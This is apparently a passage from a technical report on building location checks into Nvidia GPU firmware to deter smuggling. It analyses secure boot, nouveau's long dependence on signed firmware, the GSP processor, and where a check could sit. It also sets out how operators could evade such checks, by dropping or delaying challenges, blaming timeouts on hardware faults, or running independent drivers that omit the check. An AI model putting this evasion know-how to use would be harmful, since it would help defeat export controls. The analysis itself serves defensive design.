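On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the driver had to extract code from the Video BIOS and manage several programs on SEC2 and the GSP before GSP-RM could run. On Hopper and Blackwell, according to the Linux kernel documentation, a single exchange of messages with FSP replaces these stages. That should leave fewer points at which a modified driver could interfere.

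### What researchers could not observe

Gu and colleagues could see every message that the open driver sent to the GPU, but not what happened after it arrived. The firmware is closed, so they inferred each processor's role from this traffic and then compared their conclusions with Nvidia's patents. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 takes place entirely inside the GPU, so their only evidence for that step was the forum reply.

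Public accounts disagree about which component handles attestation. A talk at Nvidia's 2023 developer conference assigned it to FSP, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. According to the forum reply, a partition of the GSP's software signs the messages. Gu and colleagues consider the difference between FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security, since both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is reasonable for confidential computing, but someone designing a location check would need to know which component signs, because the operator must not be able to alter the firmware that can use the signing key.

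Blackwell's start-up process is also uncertain. Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, in a process similar to FSP's. But according to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 does not help start the GSP on either Hopper or Blackwell. Both could be right if Blackwell supports two start-up methods, or if different Blackwell products use different methods.

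The Linux description has a more basic gap in the first test of the acceptance condition, where FSP checks GSP-FMC against a public key that the driver sends. If FSP accepted any key, an operator could send their own, and the signature would prove nothing. FSP must therefore compare the key with something already in the chip, as Caliptra does with its fuses, but the description leaves this step out. The hardware probably includes it, since Gu and colleagues describe the programs as signed by Nvidia specifically, though outsiders largely have to take this on trust.

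Gu and colleagues also tested how much of the GPU's control interface the host can still reach after start-up. They read about 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space, the addresses through which software controls the hardware. In ordinary operation, 7.94 percent returned values other than zero or an error code. With confidential computing switched on, the figure fell to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, because a firewall inside the GPU hid most of the rest. Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do. In ordinary operation, a server's administrator can change control registers as well as read them, so a location check in signed firmware would have to withstand interference from the host even after a valid boot.

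Nvidia has shown little interest in filling these gaps. In *About CE and SEC2*, a 2023 forum thread, a developer asked about SEC2 and the GPU's copy engines and was told that these were internal names for parts of the silicon and that Nvidia did not document them further.

### Which features are general

Caliptra and Hopper have much in common. Both start from code that nobody can change, verify later code with public-key signatures, hand over control in stages, and have some protection against old versions. These features are standard practice and do not depend on anything peculiar to GPUs. The designs differ in who has to approve firmware and in how much outsiders can inspect:

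| Feature | Caliptra | Nvidia Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| First code to run | Boot ROM inside the chip | Boot ROM of the external chip if present, then FSP's boot ROM |
| Who signs the firmware | Manufacturer and owner | Nvidia |
| Signature method | ECDSA plus a post-quantum method | RSA for GSP-FMC |
| Protection against old versions | Minimum in fuses, unless disabled | Rollback protection in the external chip |
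| Source code | Public for hardware and firmware | Mostly closed |

Requiring the owner's signature on firmware could let the owner block a location check. Large cloud companies do not want a supplier to change the firmware in their data centers without permission, so the Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance requires a signature from the owner as well as the manufacturer. The owner can also fix a hash of its public key in the chip's fuses, after which the chip refuses firmware without that owner's signature. The owner of such a chip could not remove a location check from a signed release, because the manufacturer's signature would no longer match, but could refuse to sign any release that contained one. A regulator who wanted to add a check to such chips after they were sold would therefore need their owners' cooperation.

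Caliptra also requires each image to pass two signature checks. One uses ECDSA, a common method that a large quantum computer could break, and the other uses a method designed to resist such computers, so an attacker would have to break both. OpenTitan has a similar requirement, according to its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*. The message that starts Nvidia's GSP contains an RSA signature, which is also vulnerable to quantum computers. An ordinary smuggler is unlikely to have such a computer soon, but a boot ROM cannot be updated later to use a new signature method.

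A chip that contains Caliptra may still run some unsigned firmware. In passive mode, Caliptra authenticates its own firmware but only records hashes of the other firmware on the chip, and the chip's maker has to decide what to block. Version 2.0, released in July 2025, added a subsystem mode in which Caliptra also authorizes the rest of the firmware. A buyer or regulator would need to know which mode a chip uses.

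Caliptra's clearest advantage is that outsiders can study it. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to assess the design in August and September 2023, and NCC Group (2023) published a 71-page report. Publishing the source code may help an operator look for mistakes, but it does not help them change the boot ROM in a finished chip. CHIPS Alliance lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as planned uses. Caliptra takes up only about a quarter of a square millimeter of silicon and needs less than 200 milliseconds to boot and create its chain of identity certificates.

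### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves the firmware's origin and integrity, but the proof of origin depends on how well the manufacturer protects its private key. Petrie points out that an attacker could steal the key, or persuade an employee to approve a modified version or add a backdoor. In each case, the chip would accept the firmware as genuine.

A signature does not show that the firmware is current. Caliptra images contain dates, which the ROM copies into certificates, but the version minimum, not the dates, determines whether firmware is rejected as too old.

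A signature also doesn't show that the code is free of bugs. The manufacturer signs a release because it believes the code is good enough to ship, but may discover a serious flaw a month later. Petrie warns that someone could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely if nobody raises the minimum version above it. Secure boot may even preserve the flaw, because it ensures that the faulty code runs exactly as the manufacturer wrote it.

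A signature also need not tie firmware to one chip or board. Manufacturers usually sign one image for a whole product line because signing separately for every chip would be impractical. Caliptra's signed header contains no identifier for an individual device, so the same image can pass the tests on every chip with the same approved keys. By contrast, a signed request to unlock Caliptra's debugging functions on a finished chip must include that chip's identifier and a random number the chip has just issued, so the signature can't be used on another chip or reused later. A manufacturer that wants firmware to run only on a certain model must include the model in the signed material and have the boot code check it against the hardware.

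Settings can change what signed firmware does without affecting its signature. The Linux kernel documentation describes an interface in FSP for reading and changing a GPU's configuration without a firmware update. The settings cover features such as vGPU and confidential computing, and the GPU stores their persistent values in a separate memory area. If a manufacturer made a location check optional in the same way, an operator with permission to change the setting could turn the check off without invalidating any signature. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to leave out the setting or require its own authorization to change it.

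Most importantly for a regulator, a signature does not show that the firmware performs a location check. Nvidia has signed many releases that have nothing to do with location, and its GPUs accept them because their signatures are valid. Even if the right firmware is running, the host may never pass it a challenge. Secure boot takes place inside the chip and sends no result to an outside verifier, who would need signed measurements from the chip to learn which firmware it had started.

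## The nouveau driver and Nvidia's signed firmware

Nouveau is a Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, written by volunteers and a few paid developers with little help from Nvidia. Since 2014 it has had to run on chips that give full privileges only to firmware signed by Nvidia. Its developers had good reasons to want their own firmware on those chips, but after more than a decade nouveau still doesn't include any. This is one of the longest public tests of signature enforcement on GPUs, although nouveau's developers were not typical attackers.

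### Learning the hardware by watching it

Martin Peres wrote in *Reverse engineering power management on NVIDIA GPUs* (2013) that Nvidia had not published enough documentation to support 3D graphics on any desktop GPU since 2002. Nouveau's developers worked out how the hardware behaved by recording what Nvidia's own driver read from and wrote to the GPU's registers, then changing registers one at a time and watching the effect. To find which register controlled which clock, they used the GPU's internal counters to count a clock's cycles before and after changing a register.

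The method was slow but worked. Nouveau entered the Linux kernel in version 2.6.33, and by 2012 its 3D support was no longer considered experimental on most cards. The developers also worked out the instruction set of the small processors inside the GPU and wrote an assembler for it, so they could write firmware as well as a driver.

### Reclocking

Reclocking means changing the frequencies at which the parts of a GPU run. The GPU makes each frequency by multiplying a fixed reference by a ratio that software chooses:

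F_out = F_in × N/M

With a 27 MHz crystal as the reference and a ratio of 15, for example, the result is 405 MHz. A higher frequency gives more calculations per second but also uses more power. Peres gives the relation as

P = V × I_leak + C × f × V²

where V is the voltage, I_leak is the current that leaks through the transistors, C is their capacitance and f is the frequency. Higher frequencies need higher voltages, so power use rises faster than speed. Software that raises the clocks therefore has to manage the voltage and the cooling too.

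When a card powers on, its Video BIOS sets moderate clock speeds and leaves the driver to raise them. *REclock* (Spliet, 2014) describes an older card whose core and memory both started at 405 MHz, with maximums of 606 MHz and 790 MHz respectively. If the driver can't change the clock speeds, the card stays at its start-up speed.

The power management unit (PMU), a microcontroller inside the GPU, does much of this work. For example, memory can't answer requests while its clock is changing, but a connected screen reads from it throughout each frame. The change has to fit into the pause between two frames, which lasts 400 to 500 microseconds and comes once every 16.6 milliseconds on an ordinary screen. The PMU has its own timers and direct access to the GPU's registers, so it can time the change more reliably than a busy host CPU. Peres found that Nvidia's firmware for the PMU also managed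 the fan and enforced the power budget.

Nouveau's developers could program the PMU themselves on cards up to the first Maxwell generation. In *Power management update on Nouveau*, Karol Herbst (2016) listed fan control as working up to that generation and engine reclocking as working on most cards.

### What Nvidia signed, released and withheld

The second Maxwell generation, sold as the GeForce GTX 900 series from September 2014, changed this. That month Andy Ritger of Nvidia told nouveau's mailing list that only firmware signed by Nvidia would be able to use some of the chip's functions. The restriction applied to the Falcons, the family of microcontrollers that includes the PMU. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Ritger (2014) described the restricted set as small but expected it to grow, and guessed that the decision would not be popular.

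A Falcon can still run unsigned code, but with fewer privileges. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three privilege levels: non-secure, light secure and heavy secure. Heavy secure code is the most trusted and can reach nearly everything on the chip.

The restrictions affected graphics as well as power management. Nouveau could not start the graphics engine on these cards until Nvidia released signed firmware for it in February 2016. The release included a signed loader that runs on the PMU. Once the hardware has verified the loader, the loader sets aside a write-protected region of the GPU's memory and verifies the other firmware there. Alexandre Courbot of Nvidia explained that the company had built this loader specially for nouveau and that it would load only the graphics firmware. Courbot (2016) acknowledged in *GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*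 that nouveau still could not use firmware for the PMU. Nvidia could decide which of the chip's functions outsiders could use by choosing which firmware to sign.

Nouveau's developers had 3D games running within a day of Nvidia's release of the signed firmware, according to *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*, an article on the Linux news site Phoronix. They had waited 17 months for the files, so the delay was clearly not due to a lack of skill.

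The next generation, Pascal, had the same problems. In *Nouveau Status update*, a 2017 talk at the graphics conference XDC, the developers complained that graphics firmware had arrived a year after launch and that power-management firmware was still missing. Without it, nouveau couldn't change the cards' clock speeds or control their fans. Courbot had left Nvidia by then, and the developers' most important requests were going unanswered.

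Nvidia later published a large set of hardware documents on the Kepler, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, including material on memory clocks and power states. But as TechRadar's *Nvidia gives a major boost to Nouveau open source driver for Linux* pointed out, the documents did not solve the problem of signed firmware. Developers still had no permission to change the clocks, even though they could now read how they worked.

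### A partial way around

The block on second-generation Maxwell cards was incomplete. Herbst's experimental patches included what Phoronix's *Experimental Nouveau Reclocking Patches Updated, Including For Maxwell GPUs* called a "hacky workaround" for reclocking them. The fan was the harder problem because, according to Nouveau's status page, the driver can't control the fan on them without heavy secure firmware. Anyone who reclocks these cards therefore needs a fan that the GPU doesn't control.

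The risk of overheating is a serious obstacle for a driver that has to be safe on millions of home computers. It would matter much less in a data center, where GPUs often have no fans of their own and rely on the server's cooling. The signature protected the clocks on these cards only through this risk, which an operator with good cooling could have accepted. A manufacturer that wants signed firmware to enforce a location check would have to make sure the chip can't do useful work through functions that don't require signed firmware.

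### What the missing firmware cost

*Nouveau Summer 2018 vs. NVIDIA Linux Performance* (2018) compares nouveau with Nvidia's driver on the same computer. The GTX 980 Ti and GTX 1080 Ti require signed firmware, while the GTX 750 Ti and GTX 780 Ti predate that requirement. The figures below are frames per second at 1920 × 1080 resolution for the game BioShock Infinite on low settings and for Heaven, a demanding graphics test.

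| Card | BioShock, nouveau | BioShock, Nvidia | Nouveau's share | Heaven, nouveau | Heaven, Nvidia | Nouveau's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 750 Ti | 37.9 | 92.0 | 41% | 20.2 | 31.2 | 65% |
| GTX 780 Ti | 61.3 | 206.7 | 30% | 53.9 | 84.7 | 64% |
| GTX 980 Ti | 20.9 | 217.9 | 10% | 19.7 | 111.6 | 18% |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 22.6 | 237.4 | 10% | 20.4 | 197.0 | 10% |

With nouveau, the GTX 1080 Ti was slower in BioShock than the GTX 750 Ti, a budget card from two generations earlier. Results were somewhat better in lighter games such as OpenArena, where the GTX 980 Ti ran at 26 percent of its speed with Nvidia's driver.

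Part of the gap comes from nouveau's less efficient graphics software, which also left it well behind on the older cards that it could reclock. Dividing the older GTX 780 Ti's share by each newer card's share gives a rough estimate of the slowdown caused by the signature requirement, a factor of about three in BioShock and between about three and a half and six in Heaven. This assumes that nouveau's software was equally good on all the cards, which overrates it on the newer ones, so the true slowdown may have been a bit smaller.

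Dave Airlie of Red Hat, who maintains the Linux kernel's graphics code, said the lack of reclocking also made it hard to justify other work on the driver. In *nouveau*, he reported that the project had only one full-time developer, that companies kept hiring its contributors away, and that only Nvidia could really debug the signed firmware.

### How the impasse ended on newer cards

A change in Nvidia's own design solved the problem. Nvidia's GPUs have contained a GSP since the Turing generation of 2018, and in 2022 Nvidia moved most of its driver's proprietary functions into the GSP's firmware and let Linux distributions ship it. Nouveau could then use the same signed firmware as Nvidia's driver for power management, instead of depending on a special version that Nvidia had little reason to maintain.

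The code that starts this firmware from nouveau, *drm/nouveau/gsp/r535* (Skeggs, 2023), became part of Linux 6.7. Nouveau can now run these GPUs at full speed, according to *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023), which reports on a talk by Airlie. However, the firmware files were 20 to 30 megabytes each, many calls were undocumented, and Nvidia could change the interface with any release. At first, nouveau used the firmware by default only on the Ada generation, and owners of Turing and Ampere cards had to turn it on.

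Skeggs left the project around the time of the merge and later joined Nvidia. While there, Skeggs (2025) extended nouveau to the Hopper and Blackwell generations with the patches in *add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, which again use Nvidia's GSP firmware.

| Generation | Launch | Firmware available to nouveau | Reclocking in nouveau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, first | 2014 | Developers could write their own | Works, but the user sets the clocks |
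| Maxwell, second | 2014 | Graphics only, from 2016 | Experimental patches only |
| Pascal | 2016 | Graphics only, about a year after launch | No |
| Volta | 2017 | No firmware for reclocking | No |
| Turing and Ampere | 2018 and 2020 | GSP firmware | Optional from Linux 6.7 |
| Ada | 2022 | GSP firmware | On by default from Linux 6.7 |

Nouveau still cannot reclock second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards, because they have no GSP to take over the work. Its status page marked reclocking on all three as "TODO" in March 2026. The page describes itself as only a rough approximation, and it gives the same mark to first-generation Maxwell, where Pierre Moreau's *Power Management under Nouveau* (2017) reports that reclocking worked. For the three later generations, however, the page agrees with the developers' other accounts. Volta includes the V100, which was Nvidia's main AI chip before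 the A100. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that an unofficial driver released in late 2026 raises the V100's memory clocks, but the article does not describe any way around Nvidia's signatures.

Nouveau regained its speed by running Nvidia's own firmware. If that firmware contained a location check, switching from Nvidia's driver to nouveau would not remove it, although nouveau, like any host driver, could still withhold the check's challenges from the firmware.

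### How much this says about a determined attacker

The nouveau case is good evidence that reverse engineering alone does not defeat a signature. Nouveau's developers understood the microcontrollers well enough to program them, and later had Nvidia's own documents, but they could not produce a valid signature without Nvidia's private key. AI tools have since made reverse engineering much easier (AI helped to write the unofficial driver of 2026), but more knowledge of the hardware would not have given the developers that key.

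The signature check went unbroken for ten years, but this is weak evidence that nobody could have broken it, because there is little sign that nouveau's developers seriously tried. They asked Nvidia for firmware, waited for it, and complained at conferences when it didn't come. With one full-time developer, the project could hardly have spared anyone to attack the check.

They also needed a solution they could publish. Nouveau is part of the Linux kernel, so its code has to be lawful, reliable and open to inspection by anyone, including Nvidia. A stolen signing key or an exploit that Nvidia could block in its next product would have been useless to them. A smuggling network, however, can use a stolen key, or keep a flaw secret for years and exploit it only on its own servers.

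Nouveau was stopped partly by legal and maintenance problems rather than cryptography. Nvidia's own driver, which anyone could download, contained signed firmware that could reclock the cards. Nouveau's developers said in 2017 that they could not legally redistribute those files, and Courbot had explained that the firmware changed in step with Nvidia's driver, which made it hard for anyone else to support. An operator who ignored the license and needed only one version to work would have faced a much lower barrier. But the operator could only have run Nvidia's firmware unmodified, and removing a location check requires changing it.

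Most Linux users also had little incentive to break the signature, because anyone who wanted full speed from a GTX 1080 Ti could install Nvidia's driver for free. A smuggler with a warehouse of locked AI chips would have far more to gain and could pay specialists. Nouveau's experience suggests that these specialists would make little progress by studying the driver and would do better to look for mistakes in the code that checks the signatures.

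## The GPU System Processor: driver functions that moved onto the chip

The firmware that lets nouveau run newer cards at full speed contains much of what used to be in Nvidia's host driver. It runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which Nvidia introduced with the Turing generation. A location check there would be much harder to remove than one on the host, but the host still supplies the GSP's firmware, instructions and only route to the network.

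### What GSP is

The GSP is a 64-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. According to RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, the GSP has full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory and display controllers. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* adds that the GSP reduces the CPU's direct access to the GPU.

Nvidia calls the core of its driver the Resource Manager. When GSP is in use, part of the Resource Manager runs on the host's CPU and part runs on GSP, according to an Nvidia note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The part on GSP is GSP-RM, the large program that starts once secure boot has verified it.

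Nvidia moved driver functions onto the GSP in stages. Nvidia's *Chapter 43. GSP Firmware*, written for driver 525.53, lists only some data center products, such as the T4, A100 and A40, as using the firmware by default. It also warns that display and power management did not yet work correctly with the firmware. By driver 575.64, *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* lists the firmware as the default on all GPUs from Turing onward. Nvidia says it moved the work to improve performance, since code on the chip can reach the hardware with less delay than code on the CPU.

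### How the driver sends a request

The driver and GSP exchange messages through a shared area of the host's memory. Engineers call this a remote procedure call (RPC), because a program on one processor asks a program on another to run a function. Gu and colleagues traced these calls on an H100, and the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes the message format that nouveau uses. In outline:

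1. At start-up, the driver sets aside memory for two queues, one for commands and one for status messages, and tells GSP where they are.
2. To make a request, the driver writes a message into the command queue. The message contains a header for managing the queue, a second header that identifies the function, and the function's parameters.
3. GSP reads the message, checks it and runs the function.
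4. GSP writes the result into the status queue, and the driver collects it.

A message can occupy at most 16 pages of memory, so the driver splits longer ones. The driver can wait for a reply or continue without one. Gu and colleagues found encodings for 1,588 types of command in Nvidia's software development kit. A location check could add a new command to carry a landmark's challenge to the GSP and return a signed reply.

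### Which work moved and which stayed

Nvidia has not published a full list of GSP's functions, but its documentation and the work of outside developers give the main divisions:

| Task | GSP firmware | Host software |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Initializes the GPU | Supplies the firmware and triggers its start |
| Clocks, power and temperature | Manages them | Sends requests and displays readings |
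| Memory | Copies data to and from protected GPU memory in confidential computing mode | Manages the address space that the CPU and GPU share |
| Errors | Collects memory faults in confidential computing mode and notifies the driver | Processes the faults and writes the error log |
| Virtual GPUs | Creates them and keeps them apart | Runs the virtual machines that use them |
| AI programs | No documented role in running each calculation | CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, prepares and submits the work |

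The change removed a lot of work for developers of independent drivers. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, the project page for nouveau's intended successor, explains that most of the hardware details nouveau's developers had to reverse engineer are now inside GSP's firmware. The new driver can request a result from GSP, so its developers don't need to know which registers produce it.

The last row of the table shows a limit on what a check on GSP could block. Gu and colleagues concluded that CUDA's host software mostly handles running programs and moving their data. GSP controls the GPU's operating conditions, so a check there would have to act through something like clock speeds. That could still hurt performance. The nouveau benchmarks suggest that gaming cards stuck at their start-up clocks lose about two-thirds of their speed or more, although a data center GPU might lose a different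 amount.

### Why Nvidia could publish its kernel modules

In May 2022, Nvidia began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules, starting with driver release 515. The open modules were ready for production use on Turing and Ampere data center GPUs, which Nvidia attributed to the gradual introduction of the GSP over the previous year. They work with the same signed firmware and closed libraries, including CUDA, as the closed modules.

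The independent developer's blog threedots.ovh explained that once a large part of the driver runs on GSP, Nvidia can keep that part secret without putting any closed code in the host's kernel. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware*, Hector Martin, a developer who worked on Linux for Apple computers, criticized Nvidia for moving most of the driver to firmware and making the open part call into it. He counted almost 900 functions in the firmware.

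File sizes give a rough idea of how the driver is split between the host and the GSP. threedots.ovh found that in driver 515.43.04, the main closed kernel binary was 44 MB, its open equivalent was 6.3 MB, and the GSP firmware was 39 MB. The open binary and the firmware add up to almost the size of the closed binary, but this is partly a coincidence, because the closed binary also contains firmware for other processors and supports GPUs older than Turing. The GSP firmware file contains roughly 10 MB of executable code for the Resource Manager and 29 MB of data, according to its list of contents. It also has separate signature sections for several chip families.

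The open modules have since become the default, a change that *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced for release 560. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* said that the default was chosen largely because of the effort of testing three configurations: closed modules without GSP, closed modules with it, and open modules. The person who replied knew of no plans to publish the rest of the driver stack.

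Nvidia says only the open kernel modules work on Blackwell and later GPUs, so it cannot hide a location check in a closed kernel module on those chips. It would have to put the check in firmware or in one of the closed libraries, and the closed libraries gave little protection against the Tsinghua team.

Nvidia does not enforce every restriction on the GSP. The RTX 4090 has a GSP, yet Tiny Corp. could enable direct transfers between these cards by changing the open host driver. To protect a restriction with signed firmware, Nvidia has to move the check onto the chip.

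### One location check in three places

Suppose that Nvidia writes a check that answers a landmark's challenge once a day. If two days pass without a successful answer, the check holds the GPU at a low clock speed. Nvidia could put this check in the host agent, the kernel module or GSP's firmware:

| Location | What the operator has to defeat | Who can write an update | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
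| Host agent | Nothing beyond the agent's own code | Nvidia, or anyone if the source is public | Operator |
| Kernel module | Driver signing, which the operator controls | Nvidia, Linux distributors or anyone with the source | Operator |
| GSP firmware | Nvidia's signature check, unless the GPU can run without the firmware or with an older version | Nvidia only | Operator, usually with a new driver |

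An agent is the easiest of the three to deploy and the weakest. It could lower the clocks through the driver, but the GPU can compute without the agent, so the operator could delete it and raise the clocks again.

If the check were in the kernel module, the operator couldn't delete the module without making the GPU unusable. They would have to edit it instead, as owners have done with other restrictions. Nvidia requires all parts of the driver to come from the same release, but this would do little to prevent such edits, because the operator can modify the source code of whichever release they use.

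GSP's firmware is a much harder target, because the chip should reject an edited copy. Courbot (2025) explains in *gpu*, a set of patches for the open driver nova-core, that on Ampere GPUs only signed firmware with the highest privilege level can load code onto GSP. A small bootloader then verifies the main firmware before running it.

On some GPUs, operators may have an easier way to avoid the check than breaking a signature. The closed driver, which supports the A100's generation, has a documented setting that turns off the GSP's firmware and returns its work to the host. *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* does not say whether every GPU can run this way. Nvidia could remove the setting from future drivers, but operators could keep an old driver.

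The open modules have no setting to disable GSP. In *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, Tianxiang asked why an attempt to disable GSP had failed and learned that the open modules depend on its firmware. Blackwell supports only the open modules, so an operator using Nvidia's driver there must run the firmware. The same check would therefore be harder to avoid on a Blackwell GPU than on an Ampere one that works without GSP.

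Firmware updates also give Nvidia some influence over operators. A new driver normally needs new firmware, so an operator who wants the latest version of CUDA has to accept both. Someone could rewrite the open module to work with older firmware, but they would have to repeat the work as Nvidia changed the interface. Operators who are content with their current software don't need to update. But if Nvidia included the check in the first firmware for a new generation of chips, they would have no earlier release to keep.

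### What the host can still withhold or delay

The host has to supply the GSP's firmware each time the GPU starts. Withholding the firmware is a poor strategy for an operator with a Blackwell GPU, because the GPU would be useless without it. The operator loses much less by refusing to pass on a location challenge, at least if the check only reports a location.

GSP has no network connection, so it cannot contact a landmark directly. Gu and colleagues found that it communicates only with Nvidia's kernel driver. A challenge must pass from the network to a program on the host, then to the driver and into the command queue, and the reply returns the same way. The operator can drop or delay either message at any step, even if they cannot forge the GPU's signature.

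Confidential computing does not remove this dependence. In that mode, the driver and GSP encrypt the contents of their messages, but Gu and colleagues found that the headers and the queues' position markers stay readable. An attacker on the host can change the markers so that GSP skips commands, repeats them or runs them in a different order. A location check can tolerate repeated commands if it uses a new random number for each challenge, and a skipped command produces no answer.

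The encryption also protects only against attackers outside the customer's virtual machine. The driver inside that machine negotiates the keys with GSP, so an operator who runs both the virtual machine and the server, as a smuggler using their own chips would, has the keys too. The encryption then hides nothing from the operator and does not stop them from sending GSP any command. Only checks inside the firmware and signatures made on the chip are useful against such an operator.

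NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, a guide to the driver's error messages, includes a code for a timeout while the driver waits for GSP. The guide lists six possible kinds of cause for this error, including hardware faults, driver errors, corrupted memory and overheating. An operator who blocked a challenge could blame any of them, and the log that might show otherwise is on the operator's own machine.

The driver also tolerates much longer delays than a location check can. In Tianxiang's error log, the driver waited four seconds for GSP before timing out. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometers to the measured distance, so a 50-millisecond delay would make a location reading useless without triggering that timeout. An operator could therefore spoil every reading without disturbing the GPU's ordinary work.

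Ignoring or delaying challenges is less useful to an operator when the check slows the chip. If the GSP's firmware enforces the two-day limit, blocking the challenges triggers the low clock speed that the operator wants to avoid. This again depends on secure timekeeping, because the operator must not be able to reset the count by restarting the server.

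## Independent drivers and compilers

An operator can avoid some location checks by running the GPU with other software that never calls them. This is tampering by omission, and it requires no changes to Nvidia's code. For example, if Nvidia's kernel module stopped sending work to the GPU after two missed challenges, another developer's driver without that rule would keep sending work.

Integrity checks on Nvidia's files cannot detect an independent driver that omits the location or attestation check. The files may still be on the disk with valid signatures, or the operator may never have installed them. The verifier receives no report, so it has no false evidence to examine. Omitting the check is therefore most useful when the check would otherwise block the chip. If the check only reports the chip's location, omitting it just stops the reports, which the operator could also do by unplugging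 the network cable.

Omitting the component that contains the check works only if the GPU can do useful work without it. How likely this is to succeed depends on how much of Nvidia's software other developers have replaced.

### What each project replaces

An AI program reaches the GPU through several layers of software on the host. A compiler translates the program into the GPU's instructions. A user-space driver, such as the one in Nvidia's CUDA libraries, reserves memory and submits the work. A kernel driver starts the GPU and controls access to it. Nvidia supplies all three, and independent projects exist for each:

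| Layer | Independent projects | What they still need from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Nova, nouveau | Signed firmware |
| Kernel driver | nvdriver | Firmware and the CUDA libraries |
| User-space driver | NVK | Signed firmware, loaded by a kernel driver such as nouveau |
| User-space driver | tinygrad's NV runtime | Firmware, a compiler and, on Linux, usually the kernel driver |
| Compiler | SCALE, Triton, Mojo | A working driver and firmware |
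| Translation layer | ZLUDA | No driver or firmware, because it targets AMD GPUs |

### Kernel drivers

Nova, the intended successor to nouveau, has two parts. According to Rust for Linux, nova-core boots the GSP and sends it commands, while nova-drm will provide the interface that programs use. Nova-drm is at a much earlier stage. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* slides (December 2025) reported that the GSP booted on Ampere and Ada. Support for Hopper and Blackwell was in progress, and computing and graphics were still among the "next steps".

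Six months later, the developers were still connecting Nova's two halves. In *enable calling into nova-core*, Krummrich (2026) accepted the patches that let nova-drm use nova-core's functions. By then, the Hopper and Blackwell patches had reached their twelfth version, according to LinuxBot's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*. In August, Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* described further code for both generations in the changes for Linux 7.3. In *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, Maldonado (2026) expected part of Nova's vGPU support in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. None of these updates mentions running an AI program on Nova.

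Nova is also less independent than nouveau was, because Nvidia engineers write much of it. For example, the Nvidia engineer Hubbard added the entries nova-core needs to find the firmware signatures for the Hopper and Blackwell generations in *Hopper/Blackwell: basic GPU identification* (2026). Nova loads firmware that Nvidia wrote and signed onto the chip, as Nvidia's own driver does.

Nvdriver, which Eric Hartford released on November 29, 2026, is the project closest to what a smuggler would want. It replaces Nvidia's main kernel module and leaves the CUDA libraries in place, so existing AI programs should run unmodified. According to *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (SecurityDog, 2026), Hartford built it by reverse engineering Nvidia's driver 580.178.04 with the help of AI. He reportedly did so because Nvidia's open kernel modules don't support his Tesla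 V100.

nvdriver is a direct example of tampering by omission. It aims to leave out the limits on encoding sessions and on direct transfers between GeForce cards, as well as the license timer for vGPU. But InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You*, based on a reading of the code, found some of the promised features less impressive. The feature meant to unlock Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining cards, for example, was a list of permitted models. Adding a card to a list in the driver cannot lift a limit that the card itself enforces.

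Hartford's project targets nine GPU generations, from Maxwell to Rubin, but few have been tested thoroughly. SecurityDog reports tests on only three cards from Turing to Blackwell, including an RTX 3090 and an RTX 4060, and none on Maxwell or Pascal. Langner (2026), in *nvdriver*, describes the tests on RTX cards as brief. The V100 has been tested by far the most and has no GSP, so a location check for it would have to run on the host or on one of the chip's older microcontrollers. nvdriver therefore works best on a chip where the check was already easier to omit.

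### User-space drivers

NVK is an open driver for Vulkan, a standard interface that programs use to run graphics and general computing on GPUs. It replaces Nvidia's user-space driver and relies on a kernel driver such as nouveau to start the GPU. Ekstrand (2025) explains in *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* that NVK's developers first concentrated on Turing and later cards because only those had a GSP, which allowed proper clock speeds and decent performance.

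The *NVK* page in the documentation for Mesa, the open graphics project that includes the driver, lists support for GPUs from Kepler to Ada and for consumer Blackwell cards, but not for Hopper. The developers enabled most of what Hopper needs, but Ekstrand (2025) says in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* that they couldn't test the code because most of them had no access to a Hopper GPU.

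NVK doesn't run ordinary CUDA programs, so an operator would have to move their training software to Vulkan. The driver can load Nvidia's compiled CUDA code for one purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support*, it runs Nvidia's binaries for DLSS, a feature that uses AI to enlarge game images. The developers loaded those binaries instead of writing a replacement, so they depended on Nvidia having compiled a version for each card.

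Tiny Corp., which enabled direct transfers on the RTX 4090, also makes tinygrad, software for building and running AI models. tinygrad's *Runtimes* lists two ways to use an Nvidia GPU. The CUDA runtime needs Nvidia's libraries. xl0's *Misc 2* explains that the NV runtime skips them and communicates directly with the driver. The NV runtime would avoid a location check in the CUDA libraries but not one in Nvidia's kernel module.

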